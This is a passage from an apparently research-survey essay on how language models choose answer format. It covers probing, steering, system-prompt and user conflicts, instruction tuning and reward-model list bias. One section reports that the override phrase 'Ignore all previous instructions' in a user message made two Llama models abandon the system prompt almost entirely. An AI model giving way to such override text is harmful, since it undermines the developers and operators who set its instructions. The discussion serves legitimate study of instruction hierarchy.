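Once the answer contains "1." and a first step, that text makes "2." likely, whether or not the model planned a list. A numbered list that continues to the end of the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model made a lasting choice of format. The span between the end of the prompt and the first formatting token is more informative.

### Whether the first word fixes the course

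Even if changing the state at the end of the prompt changes the format, the whole effect may pass through the first word. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found something similar in mathematical reasoning. They added a vector to one layer of a model and trained only that vector, using rewards for correct answers. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the original model and one whose weights were all trained.

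The vector was at the last layer, so it could act only on the scores of the next token. It mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word. Starting the answer with "To", without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the favoured word was "Step" and the effect was weaker. A vector one layer earlier in the Qwen model also promoted line breaks and the symbols that start code comments, which affect layout more directly.

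A format vector might seem to make the model plan a list when it does little more than change the opening words of the answer. A simple check is to force the same opening without the vector and see whether a list still follows.

Liu, Yan and colleagues studied three models that write out their reasoning before they answer (*Beyond the Opening*, October 2026). Reasoning that began with "Okay" or "Alright" tended to be long, and reasoning that began with "To" or "First" tended to be short. The difference remained when the researchers forced each opener on the same questions. For each question, the prompt and the state at its end were the same whichever opener was forced, so that state can't have fixed the length independently of the first word.

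Liu and colleagues tested whether "Okay" leads to longer reasoning by changing the early sentences that follow it. They replaced only the first word of existing reasoning and kept the next 199 tokens. On grade-school maths problems, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote another 1,019 tokens on average when the text kept its original opener, "Okay" or "Alright", compared with 483 when the opener was changed to "To" and 347 when it was changed to "First". Accuracy hardly changed. Replacing a short opener with "Okay" raised the remaining length from 43 to 75 tokens in that model and from 47 to 235 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

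The first word still affected the model's predictions long after the model wrote it, mostly at a few positions. The researchers compared the next-token probabilities under "First" and "Okay" at every position, keeping the rest of the text the same. A tenth of the positions accounted for 69% to 82% of the total difference. When the researchers stopped the most sensitive positions from attending to the first word, the gap in length shrank by 51% to 96%.

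These results concern length, and all three models learned from the outputs of a single model, DeepSeek-R1. The effect also varied by task, and on programming problems, switching to a short opener after 200 tokens cut the remaining reasoning by only 5% to 13%. The layout of a code answer may depend even less on its first word, since the request calls for code.

An unusual opener doesn't necessarily spoil an answer, which is reassuring for such experiments. Kim and No forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to start with its 20th most likely first token, which it would almost never produce on its own. It still solved 85.4% of the maths problems, compared with 87.7% when started with the most likely token. The text after the opener also varied more in content than under normal sampling.

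If layout depends as strongly on the first word, the state at the end of the prompt could cause numbered steps almost every time just by making the model nearly certain to start with "Here". The third premise would then hold, but the fourth would fail if forcing the model to start with "To" led to prose.

### Separating the state from the first word

A test for layout should therefore vary the prompt-end state and the first word independently. The recipient prompt could be "Why does limescale build up in a kettle?", which usually gets prose, and the donor "How do I descale a kettle?", which usually gets steps. For each of a few hundred such pairs, the researcher would keep the recipient's state or replace it with the donor's, and force the answer to begin with one of two openers, such as "To" or "Here". A preliminary run without patches would show which openers go with which layouts.

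The table gives invented percentages of answers with numbered steps, under three different accounts of how the model chooses.

| Prompt-end state | First word | The state decides | The first word decides | The rest of the prompt decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's | "To" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Recipient's | "Here" | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Donor's | "To" | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| Donor's | "Here" | 90% | 90% | 5% |

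An ordinary patch changes the state and the first word together, so it compares only the top and bottom rows. It would show a rise from 5% to 90% whether the state or the first word determines the format. The middle rows distinguish these two cases. Real results would probably be a mixture, and the differences between rows would show how much the state and the first word each contribute.

The patch could also carry over too much. If the model receives the whole state from "How do I descale a kettle?", it may start to answer that question, and steps would be the natural layout. The researcher should therefore check that the answers still explain limescale. A more precise patch would change only the score along a format direction u, at the last prompt token and in each layer:

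h → h + (h_donor · u − h · u)u

This is Stolfo and colleagues' formula, except that it uses the donor's score instead of the average and changes one position instead of all of them. If the answer still explains limescale but now in numbered points, the direction affects the format and not just the topic. A state copied from another prompt that leads to prose would be a control, since any change in layout would then come from the disturbance itself.

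Liu and colleagues' replacement test needs a shorter stretch of fixed text here, because the first list marker often appears within a sentence or two. For instance, the answer could open with "Sure" or "Well" and then continue with ", this takes about half an hour" in both cases. If the two openers still lead to different layouts, the first word affects the format in some way other than through the words that follow it.

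In a last, harder test of persistence, the researcher leaves the state at the end of a "how do I" prompt alone, forces a whole opening paragraph of prose, and lets the model continue. If the format was already set to numbered steps before the answer began, the model should return to them after the paragraph. To check whether the prompt-end state is responsible, the researcher would move that state towards prose and repeat the run with the same paragraph. If the steps return just as often, the model is getting them from the question rather than from that state.

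## How system prompts change the choice and the reading of it

Developers often use a system prompt to set the format of every answer, for instance by telling the model to respond only in bullet points. Such a prompt can change which format the model is likely to choose. It can also change the layer or token position at which a probe can detect the choice. A probe trained without the system prompt can fail when the prompt is added, even if a new probe trained with the prompt would still work at the same layer and position.

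Any of these can happen without the others. Suppose the model answers the kettle question with numbered steps 80% of the time when there is no system prompt. With "You are a helpful assistant", the rate may stay at 80% while every state at the end of the prompt shifts enough to make the old probe inaccurate. With "Never use lists", the rate may fall to nearly zero.

### Ways for an old probe to fail

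Suppose a system prompt adds the same vector d to the prompt-end state of every question. A linear probe's score, before the conversion to a probability, becomes:

w · (h + d) + b = (w · h + b) + w · d

If the system prompt adds the same vector d to every state, every score changes by w · d. The questions keep their order, so the AUROC stays the same, but if the change is large, the probe may predict numbered steps for all of them. A new value of b fixes this. If the system prompt instead rotates the states, or mixes their numbers in some other way, the order can change too, and the probe needs new weights. If the information is now at a different token, new weights at the old position won't help.

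The table gives invented scores for these cases.

| What the system prompt does | Old probe, balanced accuracy | Old probe, AUROC | New probe in the same place, AUROC | New probe in another place, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters to the probe | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Shifts all states equally | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Changes the direction for numbered steps | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
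| Moves the information elsewhere | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.92 |

The old probe's accuracy drops in three of the four rows, but the choice becomes readable somewhere else in only one of those three. To tell the rows apart, a researcher has to train new probes with the system prompt in place.

The system prompt must also leave some variety in the answers, because a probe has nothing to predict if every answer is a bulleted list. The probe needs a separate score for each system prompt, since on a dataset that mixes system prompts it could do well just by recognising the instruction.

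### When the system prompt and the user disagree

Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied what models do when the system prompt and the user ask for incompatible things. They wrote 41 pairs of instructions, such as "respond in valid JSON" and "explain in plain English". Five pairs concern lists, numbered sections, JSON or markdown, and a few more concern paragraphs or HTML tags. The rest are about matters such as language, tone, tense and choice of words. The team tested eight models under four conditions:

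| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| System instruction only | Respond in JSON | The task |
| User instruction only | None | Use plain English, and the task |
| Conflict | Respond in JSON | Use plain English, and the task |
| Both instructions from the user | No instruction | Both instructions, and the task |

Every pair was also tested in reverse, with plain English in the system prompt and JSON in the user's message. There were 50 tasks, and each conflict appeared in 25 combinations of wording, for a total of 114,800 prompts per model.

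When only the system prompt or only the user specified a format, every model followed the instruction at least 94% of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of answers that followed the system prompt instead of the user ranged from 10% for Llama 3.1 8B to 96%. All the models could produce the formats, so the differences come from which instruction they prioritised.

A model might favour an instruction because it comes first rather than because it is in the system prompt. To separate these effects, the team subtracted the share of cases in which the model followed the same instruction when both instructions were in the user's message.

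| Model | Change from putting the instruction in the system prompt |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 |

In three of the models, an instruction has less effect when a developer moves it into the system prompt. The chat template explains the result for Gemma 3 27B, because it has no system role and puts the system text in the user's turn.

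Wording had a large effect too. Telling gpt-oss-20b that its configuration was locked and took priority over the user raised its compliance with the system prompt by 0.27, but the same words hardly affected Llama 3.1 8B. When the user's message began "Ignore all previous instructions", both Llama models followed the system prompt in at most 2% of cases. So the system prompt's influence on the format depends heavily on the model and on what the user writes, at least when the system prompt and the user's message conflict. When they don't, the model nearly always follows the system prompt's instruction, and a probe would add little to a text baseline that can find that instruction.

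### Reading the winner at the end of the prompt

The team then trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's state at the last prompt token, using only prompts that contained a conflict. The probes had to predict whose instruction the answer would follow. Besides logistic regression and a difference of means, the researchers used a corrected difference of means:

v′ = Σ⁻¹v

Here v is the ordinary difference of means, and Σ describes how the states vary within each class. The correction gives less weight to combinations of numbers that vary a lot for other reasons.

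| Predictor | Best layer, out of 32 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 14 | 0.81 |
| Logistic regression | 20 | 0.92 |
| Corrected difference of means | 26 | 0.97 |
| Metadata, without activations | – | 0.80 |

The metadata predictor's only inputs were the pair of instructions in the prompt, which of the two was in the system prompt, and how each was worded. It did well because the language model follows some instructions much more often than others. The ordinary difference of means hardly beat it, while the best probe beat it by 17 points. But the metadata predictor added up a separate contribution from each property, so it couldn't learn, for example, that the language model tends to follow a system prompt that specifies plain English but not one that specifies JSON. A predictor that allowed for such combinations, or that also used the task, might close some of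 the gap.

The probes predict whether the system prompt or the user wins, not which format the answer takes. An answer in JSON counts as a win for the system prompt if the system prompt asked for JSON, and as a win for the user if the user did. The same format therefore appears under both labels, and a probe that detected only the coming JSON would have trouble telling them apart. Someone who has the prediction and both instructions can work out the format, but only when both the system prompt and the user specify one, which rules out the kettle question with no instructions. The 0.97 also covers all kinds of instruction, and the few pairs about layout could be easier or harder to predict than the rest.

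A high score at one position can be misleading. In two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained at the last token of the system prompt did well there but were near chance elsewhere, with balanced accuracies of 0.47 to 0.53. At that token, the model has not yet processed the user's message, so it can't have resolved a conflict between the message and the system prompt. The probes must have used the system instruction and its wording, which affect how likely the model is to follow each instruction.

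The best scores for these two models, 0.951 and 0.930, are also weaker evidence of an early choice than Llama's. Qwen's comes from the last token of its finished answer, where the format is already in the text, and gpt-oss's comes from the first token of its answer.

The probes also did not detect a general sign that the model would follow the system prompt in a conflict. When trained on one category of instruction and tested on another, they averaged 0.50 in Qwen and 0.56 in gpt-oss, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 when trained and tested on the same category. A probe trained on conflicts over tone would probably be of little use for conflicts over lists.

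### An earlier layer for system prompts?

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025), an earlier study of Llama 3.1 8B, comes closer to comparing instruction locations. Zeng gave the model conflicting instructions about language, length and keywords, and recorded its state at the last prompt token. In some prompts, one instruction was in the system prompt and the other in the user's message. In others, both were in the user's message, and social cues marked one as more important, for example by attributing it to a CEO and the other to an intern. Probes predicted whether the answer would obey the more important instruction, the other one, or neither. Their AUROC was above 0.89 in every setting and levelled off around layer 10. Zeng concludes that the model encodes the decision earlier and more strongly when the conflict involves the system prompt.

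This is hard to accept as it stands because Zeng pools the three outcomes into a single AUROC, which is high when one outcome dominates. If the outcomes occur in 80%, 10% and 10% of cases, a probe that assigns those same probabilities to every prompt has a pooled AUROC of 0.85, even though it uses no information from the prompt. The balance of outcomes differed between the kinds of conflict, which may explain some of the difference in scores.

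Zeng also found that the probe directions for system–user conflicts were nearly perpendicular to those for conflicts with social cues. The model may keep the decision in a different form when a system prompt is involved, but the difference in direction alone doesn't show this, because the choice of method also changes the direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues applied three methods to the same states and labels and got directions with average cosine similarities of only 0.02 to 0.30, and the methods worked best at different layers (14, 20 and 26). Comparing layers or directions with and without a system prompt therefore requires using the same method and estimating how much the result varies between samples of prompts.

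### Steering towards the system prompt

Balp-Straffon and colleagues also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B follow the system prompt more often. They chose four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bullets or numbers, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. They put each option in the system prompt in turn and collected 96 answers for each, which gave 768 answers per setting.

Strong steering can produce broken text that a checker wrongly counts as following the system prompt. In one setting, 27.6% of answers seemed to follow the prompt, but 98.3% of all answers were repetitive loops. The researchers used rules to discard broken answers and calculated compliance among the rest. Without steering, that compliance rate was 13.2%.

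The most successful vector was an average of four logistic-regression directions, one for each conflict, at layer 12. Adding it at a strength of 7 raised compliance to 0.530. At a strength of 5, compliance reached 0.395 with the average vector but only 0.11 to 0.26 with the individual directions. The corrected difference of means best separated the two outcomes at this layer, but adding it raised compliance to at most 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition.

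The two conflicts about format responded differently:

| System prompt asks for | User asks for | Compliance with the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Bullets | Numbers | 0.97 |
| Numbers | Bullets | above 0.65 |
| Plain English | JSON | 0.85 |
| JSON | Plain English | hardly any |

If a direction represents only that the system prompt overrides the user, it should work for any format the system prompt specifies. The JSON results could equally be explained by the vector weakening an unusual user request, so that the model falls back on ordinary prose. The list results don't fit that explanation, because neither bullets nor numbers are ordinary prose.

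Compliance was also uneven for tense. It reached 0.95 when the system prompt asked for the present tense but hardly rose when the prompt asked for the past. Part of the gap came from the checker, which counted an answer as present tense if it lacked past-tense verbs. One steered answer about saving money passed even though it used the future tense ("You will not be able to cook meals from scratch").

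Like the earlier experiments with format vectors, the steering doesn't isolate the state at the end of the prompt, because it acted while the model generated its answers.

### How many layers a format prompt changes

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, tested system prompts on their own, without a conflicting instruction. They ran 100 questions through 17 instruction-tuned models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, under 20 system prompts in five categories. The four format prompts instructed the model to answer in JSON with two named fields, to use only bullet points, to write exactly three sentences, or to begin with "ANSWER:".

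For each layer, they compared the question's token vectors with and without the system prompt. Let X and Y be tables of these vectors, with one row per token, after subtracting the average of each column. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if the tokens have the same pattern of similarities to each other in both runs, and 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its CKA averaged below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the cutoff is about 16 standard deviations below that average (they report 300).

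| Kind of system prompt | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona, such as a Shakespearean actor | 50.3% |
| Format | 44.5% |
| Domain, such as a cardiologist | 26.2% |
| Safety | 7.3% |
| Minimal, such as "You are an AI" | 4.9% |

These are averages over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The categories overlap somewhat. One persona prompt describes an expert Python programmer who must write only code, so it is also a format instruction. It changed 54.5% of layers.

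Models differed even more than categories. Averaged over all system prompts, the share of changed layers ranged from 3.6% in Qwen2.5-1.5B to 68.8% in OLMo 2 7B. The sharpest change was in the first 6% of the network in Mistral 7B and InternLM 2.5 7B, and in the last 6% in Phi-3.5, Gemma 2, OLMo 2 and most of the Qwen models. A result about where a system prompt affects one model may therefore not hold for another.

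None of this locates the choice of format. CKA subtracts the column averages, which removes any shift that is the same for every token, and it also ignores rotations. So a system prompt could leave CKA at 1 in a layer and still make a probe trained without that prompt fail there. CKA doesn't distinguish opposite instructions either. Safety prompts and a prompt that said "You have no restrictions" changed the layers in almost the same pattern, with an average correlation of 0.997. "Use bullets" and "never use bullets" might well produce similarly close patterns.

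The paper's probes predict the category of the system prompt, not the format of the answer, from the difference between the model's states with and without the prompt. Their accuracy averaged 97.8% and was above 85% at every layer, compared with 21% by chance. But the same 19 system prompts appeared in training and testing, so the probes could be detecting each prompt's wording rather than its category. Probe directions are known to depend on wording.

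Usama and Chang tested for causes using ten requests for Python code. They took the five layers that a system prompt had changed most, replaced their activations with those from a run without the prompt, and measured the share of output lines that looked like code. They then did the same with the five least changed layers. Replacing the most changed layers had the larger effect in 16 of the 17 models. In the three largest models, it moved the share of code by more than 0.42, compared with less than 0.03 for the least changed layers.

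This is evidence that the activations affect layout, since lines of code are a visible format. But the difference between layers was almost inevitable, because in the least changed layers the researchers replaced each activation with a nearly identical one, which could have little effect. The test also compares layers, not token positions, so it doesn't show whether the last prompt token matters more than the others.

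The main result is a rank correlation of 0.761, across models, between the share of layers that system prompts change and how much the answers vary under different system prompts, as measured by the overlap in wording. Models with more changed layers give more varied answers. Without the format prompts, the correlation is 0.645. Because the correlation compares models, it doesn't show that a system prompt which changes more layers of a given model will have more influence on the layout of its answers. Usama and Chang suggest that format prompts reach deep into the model because it plans its answer around the required structure. Their measurements are compatible with that, but they come from the model's processing of the question and don't test for a plan.

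### A shift and what it leaves out

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, examined the last prompt token. They gave three language models the same texts with two different questions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?", and did the same with images for three vision-language models. They used ordinary questions rather than system prompts, but the method would suit both.

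The change in the last token's state grew with depth. Its squared size was 0.01% to 1% of the original state's in the early layers and 10% to 100% near the top. Usama and Chang found bands of changed layers instead of steady growth. The two results are compatible because Cheng and Kriegeskorte's distance includes the uniform shifts and rotations that CKA leaves out.

They then asked how complicated the change was. For each pair of questions, they looked for a single rule that would turn the states under one question into the states under the other, and tested it on new texts or images. Adding one fixed vector explained the largest share of the change, and rotations and stretches explained a little more. But they needed an affine map to come close to the arrangement of states under the second question. An affine map can mix all the numbers in a state and then shift the result.

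If system prompts work similarly, the shift would put an old probe's threshold in the wrong place, and the mixing would make its weights somewhat wrong. Resetting the threshold would recover part of the lost accuracy, but only retraining would recover the rest.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte also changed the state at the last prompt token in a single layer before the model answered. In one test, they gave LLaVA-OneVision a photo and the question "What is the capital of France?", which it normally answered with "Paris". They then added the average difference between the states for this question and for "How many people are in this image?". The answer became "two" in nearly all the examples they print, however many people were in the photo. More flexible maps produced answers such as "five" and "four" for photos with that many people.

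The fixed vector changed the kind of answer, from a city to a number, but did not make the number correct. A fixed vector might be enough to switch from prose to a list, since that is a change of kind too. But these answers were one word long, so the experiment does not show whether the effect would last until a list marker later in the response.

### How much accuracy old probes lose

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, measured how a change in prompt style affects existing probes. They trained linear probes at the last prompt token of multiple-choice questions, then applied them unchanged to the same kind of question in a bare format with only the question, the options and the word "Answer:".

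The average AUROC of probes for the correct answer fell by 11.1 points, from about 0.93 to 0.82. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the share of positive cases they caught fell by 23.7 percentage points. A uniform shift in the probes' scores can't fully explain these results, because the drop in AUROC means that the ranking of the examples changed.

Probes for the option the model would choose held up much better, and most lost only a few points. This is encouraging for predicting layout, which the model also chooses. However, the chosen letter is usually the next token, while the first list marker may come several words later.

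The bare format has no system message, but it also lacks the instruction to reply with only a letter, which a longer version in the same study includes. The loss therefore can't be attributed to the missing system message.

Bakker and Louizos also tried describing each state by its angles to the states of 300 fixed examples. Probes on these angles lost 8.1 points when they came from the same model, but only about 1 point when they were trained on a different model and selected for how well they transferred. The researchers tentatively suggest that the same-model probes lost more because a probe trained and used on a single model relies partly on features specific to that model and prompt style. A format probe that has to work under many system prompts might benefit from training on several models, or at least on several system prompts.

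A probe's threshold can also fail on new data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold for detecting harmful requests, set on one dataset, did not carry over to another. The paper recommends recalibrating the probe on data from the setting where it will be used.

Even a detector that can examine the finished answer loses accuracy when the system prompt contains a kind of rule it wasn't trained on. In *Combating Instruction Conflict via Energy-Driven Latent Conflict Detection*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector to notice when an answer breaks the system prompt's rules after the user has asked for something else. The training rules included JSON and list requirements. With the threshold set to catch 95% of violations in Mistral 7B, the detector wrongly flagged 2.67% of compliant answers under familiar kinds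 of rule and 16.59% under new ones. The new rules involved translation, language detection and picking out verbs, so accuracy might fall less when a detector trained on one layout rule is tested on another.

### Whether the choice moves

A system prompt changes activations in many layers, and in Llama 3.1 8B a probe at the last prompt token can predict which of two conflicting instructions the model will follow. The system prompt may also change where the format choice can be read, but this is only an inference, because none of these studies compares the same format probe with and without a system prompt.

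The way attention works suggests that a system prompt could make the format either easier or harder to predict. If the system prompt says "Respond only in bullet points", the format is predictable by the end of that prompt, before the user has asked anything. If it says "Use a table when you compare products", the format depends on the question, so it can't be determined before the user's message.

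A formatting instruction in the system prompt stays in the sequence, and the model can attend to it again whenever it starts a new line. The model therefore has less need to encode the format in its state at the end of the prompt than if it had worked out the format from the question alone. A system prompt could make bullets almost certain but also make the choice harder to detect before the answer starts.

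A researcher could ask a model open-ended questions under three conditions: no system prompt, a neutral one, and one that makes lists more likely without requiring them, such as "Keep answers easy to scan". They would sample answers separately in each condition, train the same kind of probe at every layer and at several positions, and test each probe in all three conditions. If the layer and position where probes predict the format best differ more between conditions than between random halves of the questions, the system prompt has changed where the format can be read.

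To find out which of these places the model uses, the researcher could prevent the answer's tokens from attending to the system prompt, while letting the last prompt token attend to it as usual. If the model still writes lists, the later positions already contain what it needs. If it stops writing lists, it was relying on the system prompt's own tokens while it wrote.

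## How instruction tuning changes the choice and the reading of it

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from instruction-tuned chat models. A base model can also write numbered steps, since its training text is full of recipes and manuals. If a probe at the end of the prompt predicts the layout of answers well in the tuned model but poorly in the base model, tuning may have created a format choice or strengthened a weak one. It may also have left the internal states mostly unchanged and only made the answers more regular, so their layout is easier to predict.

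If tuning raises the share of numbered steps in answers to the kettle question from 50% to 95%, with prose making up the rest, the resampling ceiling rises from 0.50 to 0.95. The same information in the prompt-end state can then yield a much higher score.

### Better scores after tuning

Dong and colleagues' probes predicted response length and step count less well in four base models than in the tuned versions of those models. The probes predicted the other attributes, such as the choice of animal in a story, better than guessing in both kinds of model. Dong and colleagues conclude that models learn during their original training to represent an answer's content in advance, but that tuning needs to reinforce how they represent its structure.

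However, the base and tuned models also got different prompts. The tuned models got only the question, in their chat template, while the base models got two worked examples before the question. For response length, the examples were questions with answers, each answer followed by "END OF RESPONSE" in brackets. For step counts, they were solved maths problems, and the prompt ended with the text of the new problem. The probe therefore used the last word or punctuation mark of the problem in a base model and a template token in a tuned one.

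The examples alone could have lowered the base models' scores. A base model tends to imitate the answers in its prompt, so after two answers of a paragraph each, it will probably write another paragraph. Correlations fall when the true values vary less, even if the probe's errors stay the same size. If the lengths have a standard deviation s and a well-fitted probe's errors have a standard deviation e, the correlation r satisfies:

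r² = 1 − e²/s²

As an invented example, suppose the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 60 tokens in both models. If the standard deviation of the lengths is 150 tokens for the tuned model and 75 for the base model, r is 0.92 for the tuned model and 0.60 for the base model. Dong and colleagues used equally large datasets for all models, but that does not make the spread of lengths equal.

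A base model's response length also depends on when it writes the end marker, which it has seen in only two examples, whereas a tuned model has been trained extensively to end its turns. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more orderly endings. The comparison is consistent with all three accounts of what tuning does, and it concerns length and step counts, which are only indirectly related to layout.

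### Do tuned models use more markdown?

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues tried to identify tuned models, base models and chat services from their full text or from its markdown alone.

| Models compared | Guessing | Markdown alone | Full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five chat services | 20% | 73.1% | 97.1% |
| Four tuned models | 25% | 77.7% | 96.3% |
| Base versions of those four | 25% | 38.5% | 87.3% |

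The tuned models have distinctive layouts, and the base models barely do. Sun and colleagues suggest that base models mostly write plain text, but they gave the base models web pages to continue and the other models requests from a dialogue dataset. Part of the gap may come from these prompts, since a model continuing a news article will usually write prose, whatever its training.

A second experiment, in *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), gives the opposite impression. Freeburg had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B each write ten essays of about 1,000 words, and counted markdown features such as headings, bullets and bold text. The base model's essays had 28 features in 8,186 words (3.4 per 1,000 words), and the tuned model's had 5 in 9,241 words (0.5 per 1,000).

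These counts are small, and one long list could account for most of the 28. The tuned model's rate also varies between tests. It was 1.9 per 1,000 words in another that Freeburg ran with the same kind of essay. The lower figure came from a compressed copy of the model on a local machine, so the setup may matter as much as the tuning. Among the twelve tuned models in that other test, the rate ranged from zero in GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B to 6.3 in GPT-4.1.

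Freeburg proposes that base models absorb markdown from sources such as GitHub and Stack Exchange, and that later training amplifies or suppresses it, depending on the developer. This would explain why tuned models differ so much, but it fits a high rate of markdown and a low one equally well, and Freeburg acknowledges that it is hard to test.

In *ListQA* (2026), Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested models on 9,045 factual questions whose answers are lists of three to ten items. Some questions call for a flat list and others for a nested one, in which each item has details beneath it. The prompts explained the required layout. Tuning had little effect on how often two Qwen models used the right kind of list. The rate rose from 55.9% to 62.0% in Qwen 3.5 9B and fell from 52.0% to 51.7% in Qwen 3.5 35B.

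A separate breakdown of the errors shows a clearer change. The table gives the share of all answers with each kind of error.

| Model | Version | Flat and nested items mixed | Fewer than three items | No list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 15.6% | 3.6% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Tuned | 0.7% | 29.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Base | 34.0% | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | Tuned | 11.0% | 11.0% | 2.8% |
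| Qwen 3.5 35B | Base | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | Tuned | 3.5% | 20.2% | 0.6% |

The base models often began one kind of list and switched to another. The tuned models mostly kept to one structure, even when it was the wrong one or the list was too short. This is the best evidence here that tuning makes layout more regular within an answer.

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran argue that their comparison isolates the effect of training, but it has the same weakness as Dong and colleagues' comparison. The base models got five example answers and the tuned models got none. When the benchmark runs on the full set of questions, the examples include both flat and nested lists, which might encourage a base model to mix the two.

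Letting the tuned models reason before they answered had a much larger effect than tuning. The share of answers with the right kind of list rose from 62.0% to 87.2% in Qwen 3.5 9B, and from 51.7% to 90.1% in Qwen 3.5 35B. The weights were the same with and without reasoning, so the structure of a list in these models can depend heavily on text they write after the prompt.

### Amount, distinctiveness and regularity

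The three results are compatible because they measure different things. Freeburg counted how much markdown a model uses, Sun and colleagues measured how distinctive each model's use of it is, and Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's error counts show how consistently a model structures its lists. Tuning can make a model use less markdown but use it more distinctively and structure its lists more consistently.

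Suppose four base models each put 40% of their answers under headings, 40% in lists and 20% in prose. Then 80% of their answers have visible structure, but a classifier given only the layout can't tell the models apart, so it is right 25% of the time. Now suppose that after tuning, one model always uses bullets, one numbered lists, one headings and one prose. The share of answers with visible structure has fallen to 75%, but the classifier is right every time.

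The effect of instruction tuning on format also depends on the task. An essay is normally prose, so a tuned model that follows the request may use less markdown than a base model that starts producing text like a web page. A dialogue dataset, by contrast, has many requests that suit lists.

A model that uses bullets in every answer is easy to identify, but a probe that predicts bullets for each of its answers adds no information. A probe is useful only if the layout varies between prompts and stays fairly constant across repeated answers to the same prompt. None of these three studies measured that before and after tuning.

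Much of a tuned model's style comes from its training examples. Sun and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the same ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing gives 50%). They then trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on the tuned Llama model's answers and another on the tuned Gemma model's, and a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. The classifiers used the full text, so these results reflect wording as well as layout.

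### How training can favour lists

After training on example answers, developers often train a model further on preferences between answers. Many of them use a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. It learns from pairs in which a person or another model preferred one answer to the other, and it treats the difference in scores as the logarithm of the odds that A is preferred:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

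If the preferred answers tend to contain lists, the reward model can learn to favour lists regardless of content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how few examples this takes. They removed answers with the relevant formatting from a set of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. They then repeated the training with a few extra pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list. They tested on 200 pairs of answers that differed only in list formatting.

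| Extra pairs that favour lists | How often the reward model preferred the list |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The full set had 71,600 pairs before any were removed, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. Most of the change came from the first 0.14%, or at most about 100 pairs. With 200 test pairs, a result near 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the differences between neighbouring rows below the first are uncertain. The jump from 51% is far too large to be chance.

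Zhang and colleagues then used such reward models to train chat models. They had Llama 3 8B Instruct write five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, then trained it to favour the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one. The model already used lists and bold text heavily, and it used them even more after training with any of the four reward models, including one trained without the extra pairs. In a separate experiment with a model less prone to using lists, repeated rounds of writing, scoring and training increased the formatting further. One round with 20,000 prompts had about as much effect as a single pass over 60,000.

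Training with a reward model acts on answers that the language model already produces. If the language model never wrote a table, there would be no table for the reward model to score highly. This training is therefore better at strengthening an existing tendency than at creating a new format.

It can also change how predictable the layout is. Preference training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If β is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result for prompt x and answer y is:

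P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

If all answers to a prompt get the same reward, except that lists get a bonus b, training multiplies the odds of a list by exp(b/β), where β is the penalty. Zhang and colleagues used a penalty of 0.1, so a hypothetical bonus of 0.2 would multiply the odds by about 7.4. The table applies this formula to three hypothetical cases in which the only formats are lists and prose.

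| Request | Lists before | Lists after | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why does limescale build up? | 5% | 28% | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| How do I look after a kettle? | 50% | 88% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| How do I descale a kettle? | 90% | 99% | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The layout becomes more predictable for two of the requests and less predictable for the explanation, where prose used to be nearly certain. A larger bonus would make lists nearly certain for every request, and a probe would again have nothing to distinguish. If the reward instead favoured steps for procedures and prose for explanations, all three ceilings would rise. In each case, a probe's score could change a lot even if the model chose its format at the same point as before.

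### Markdown inside a reward model

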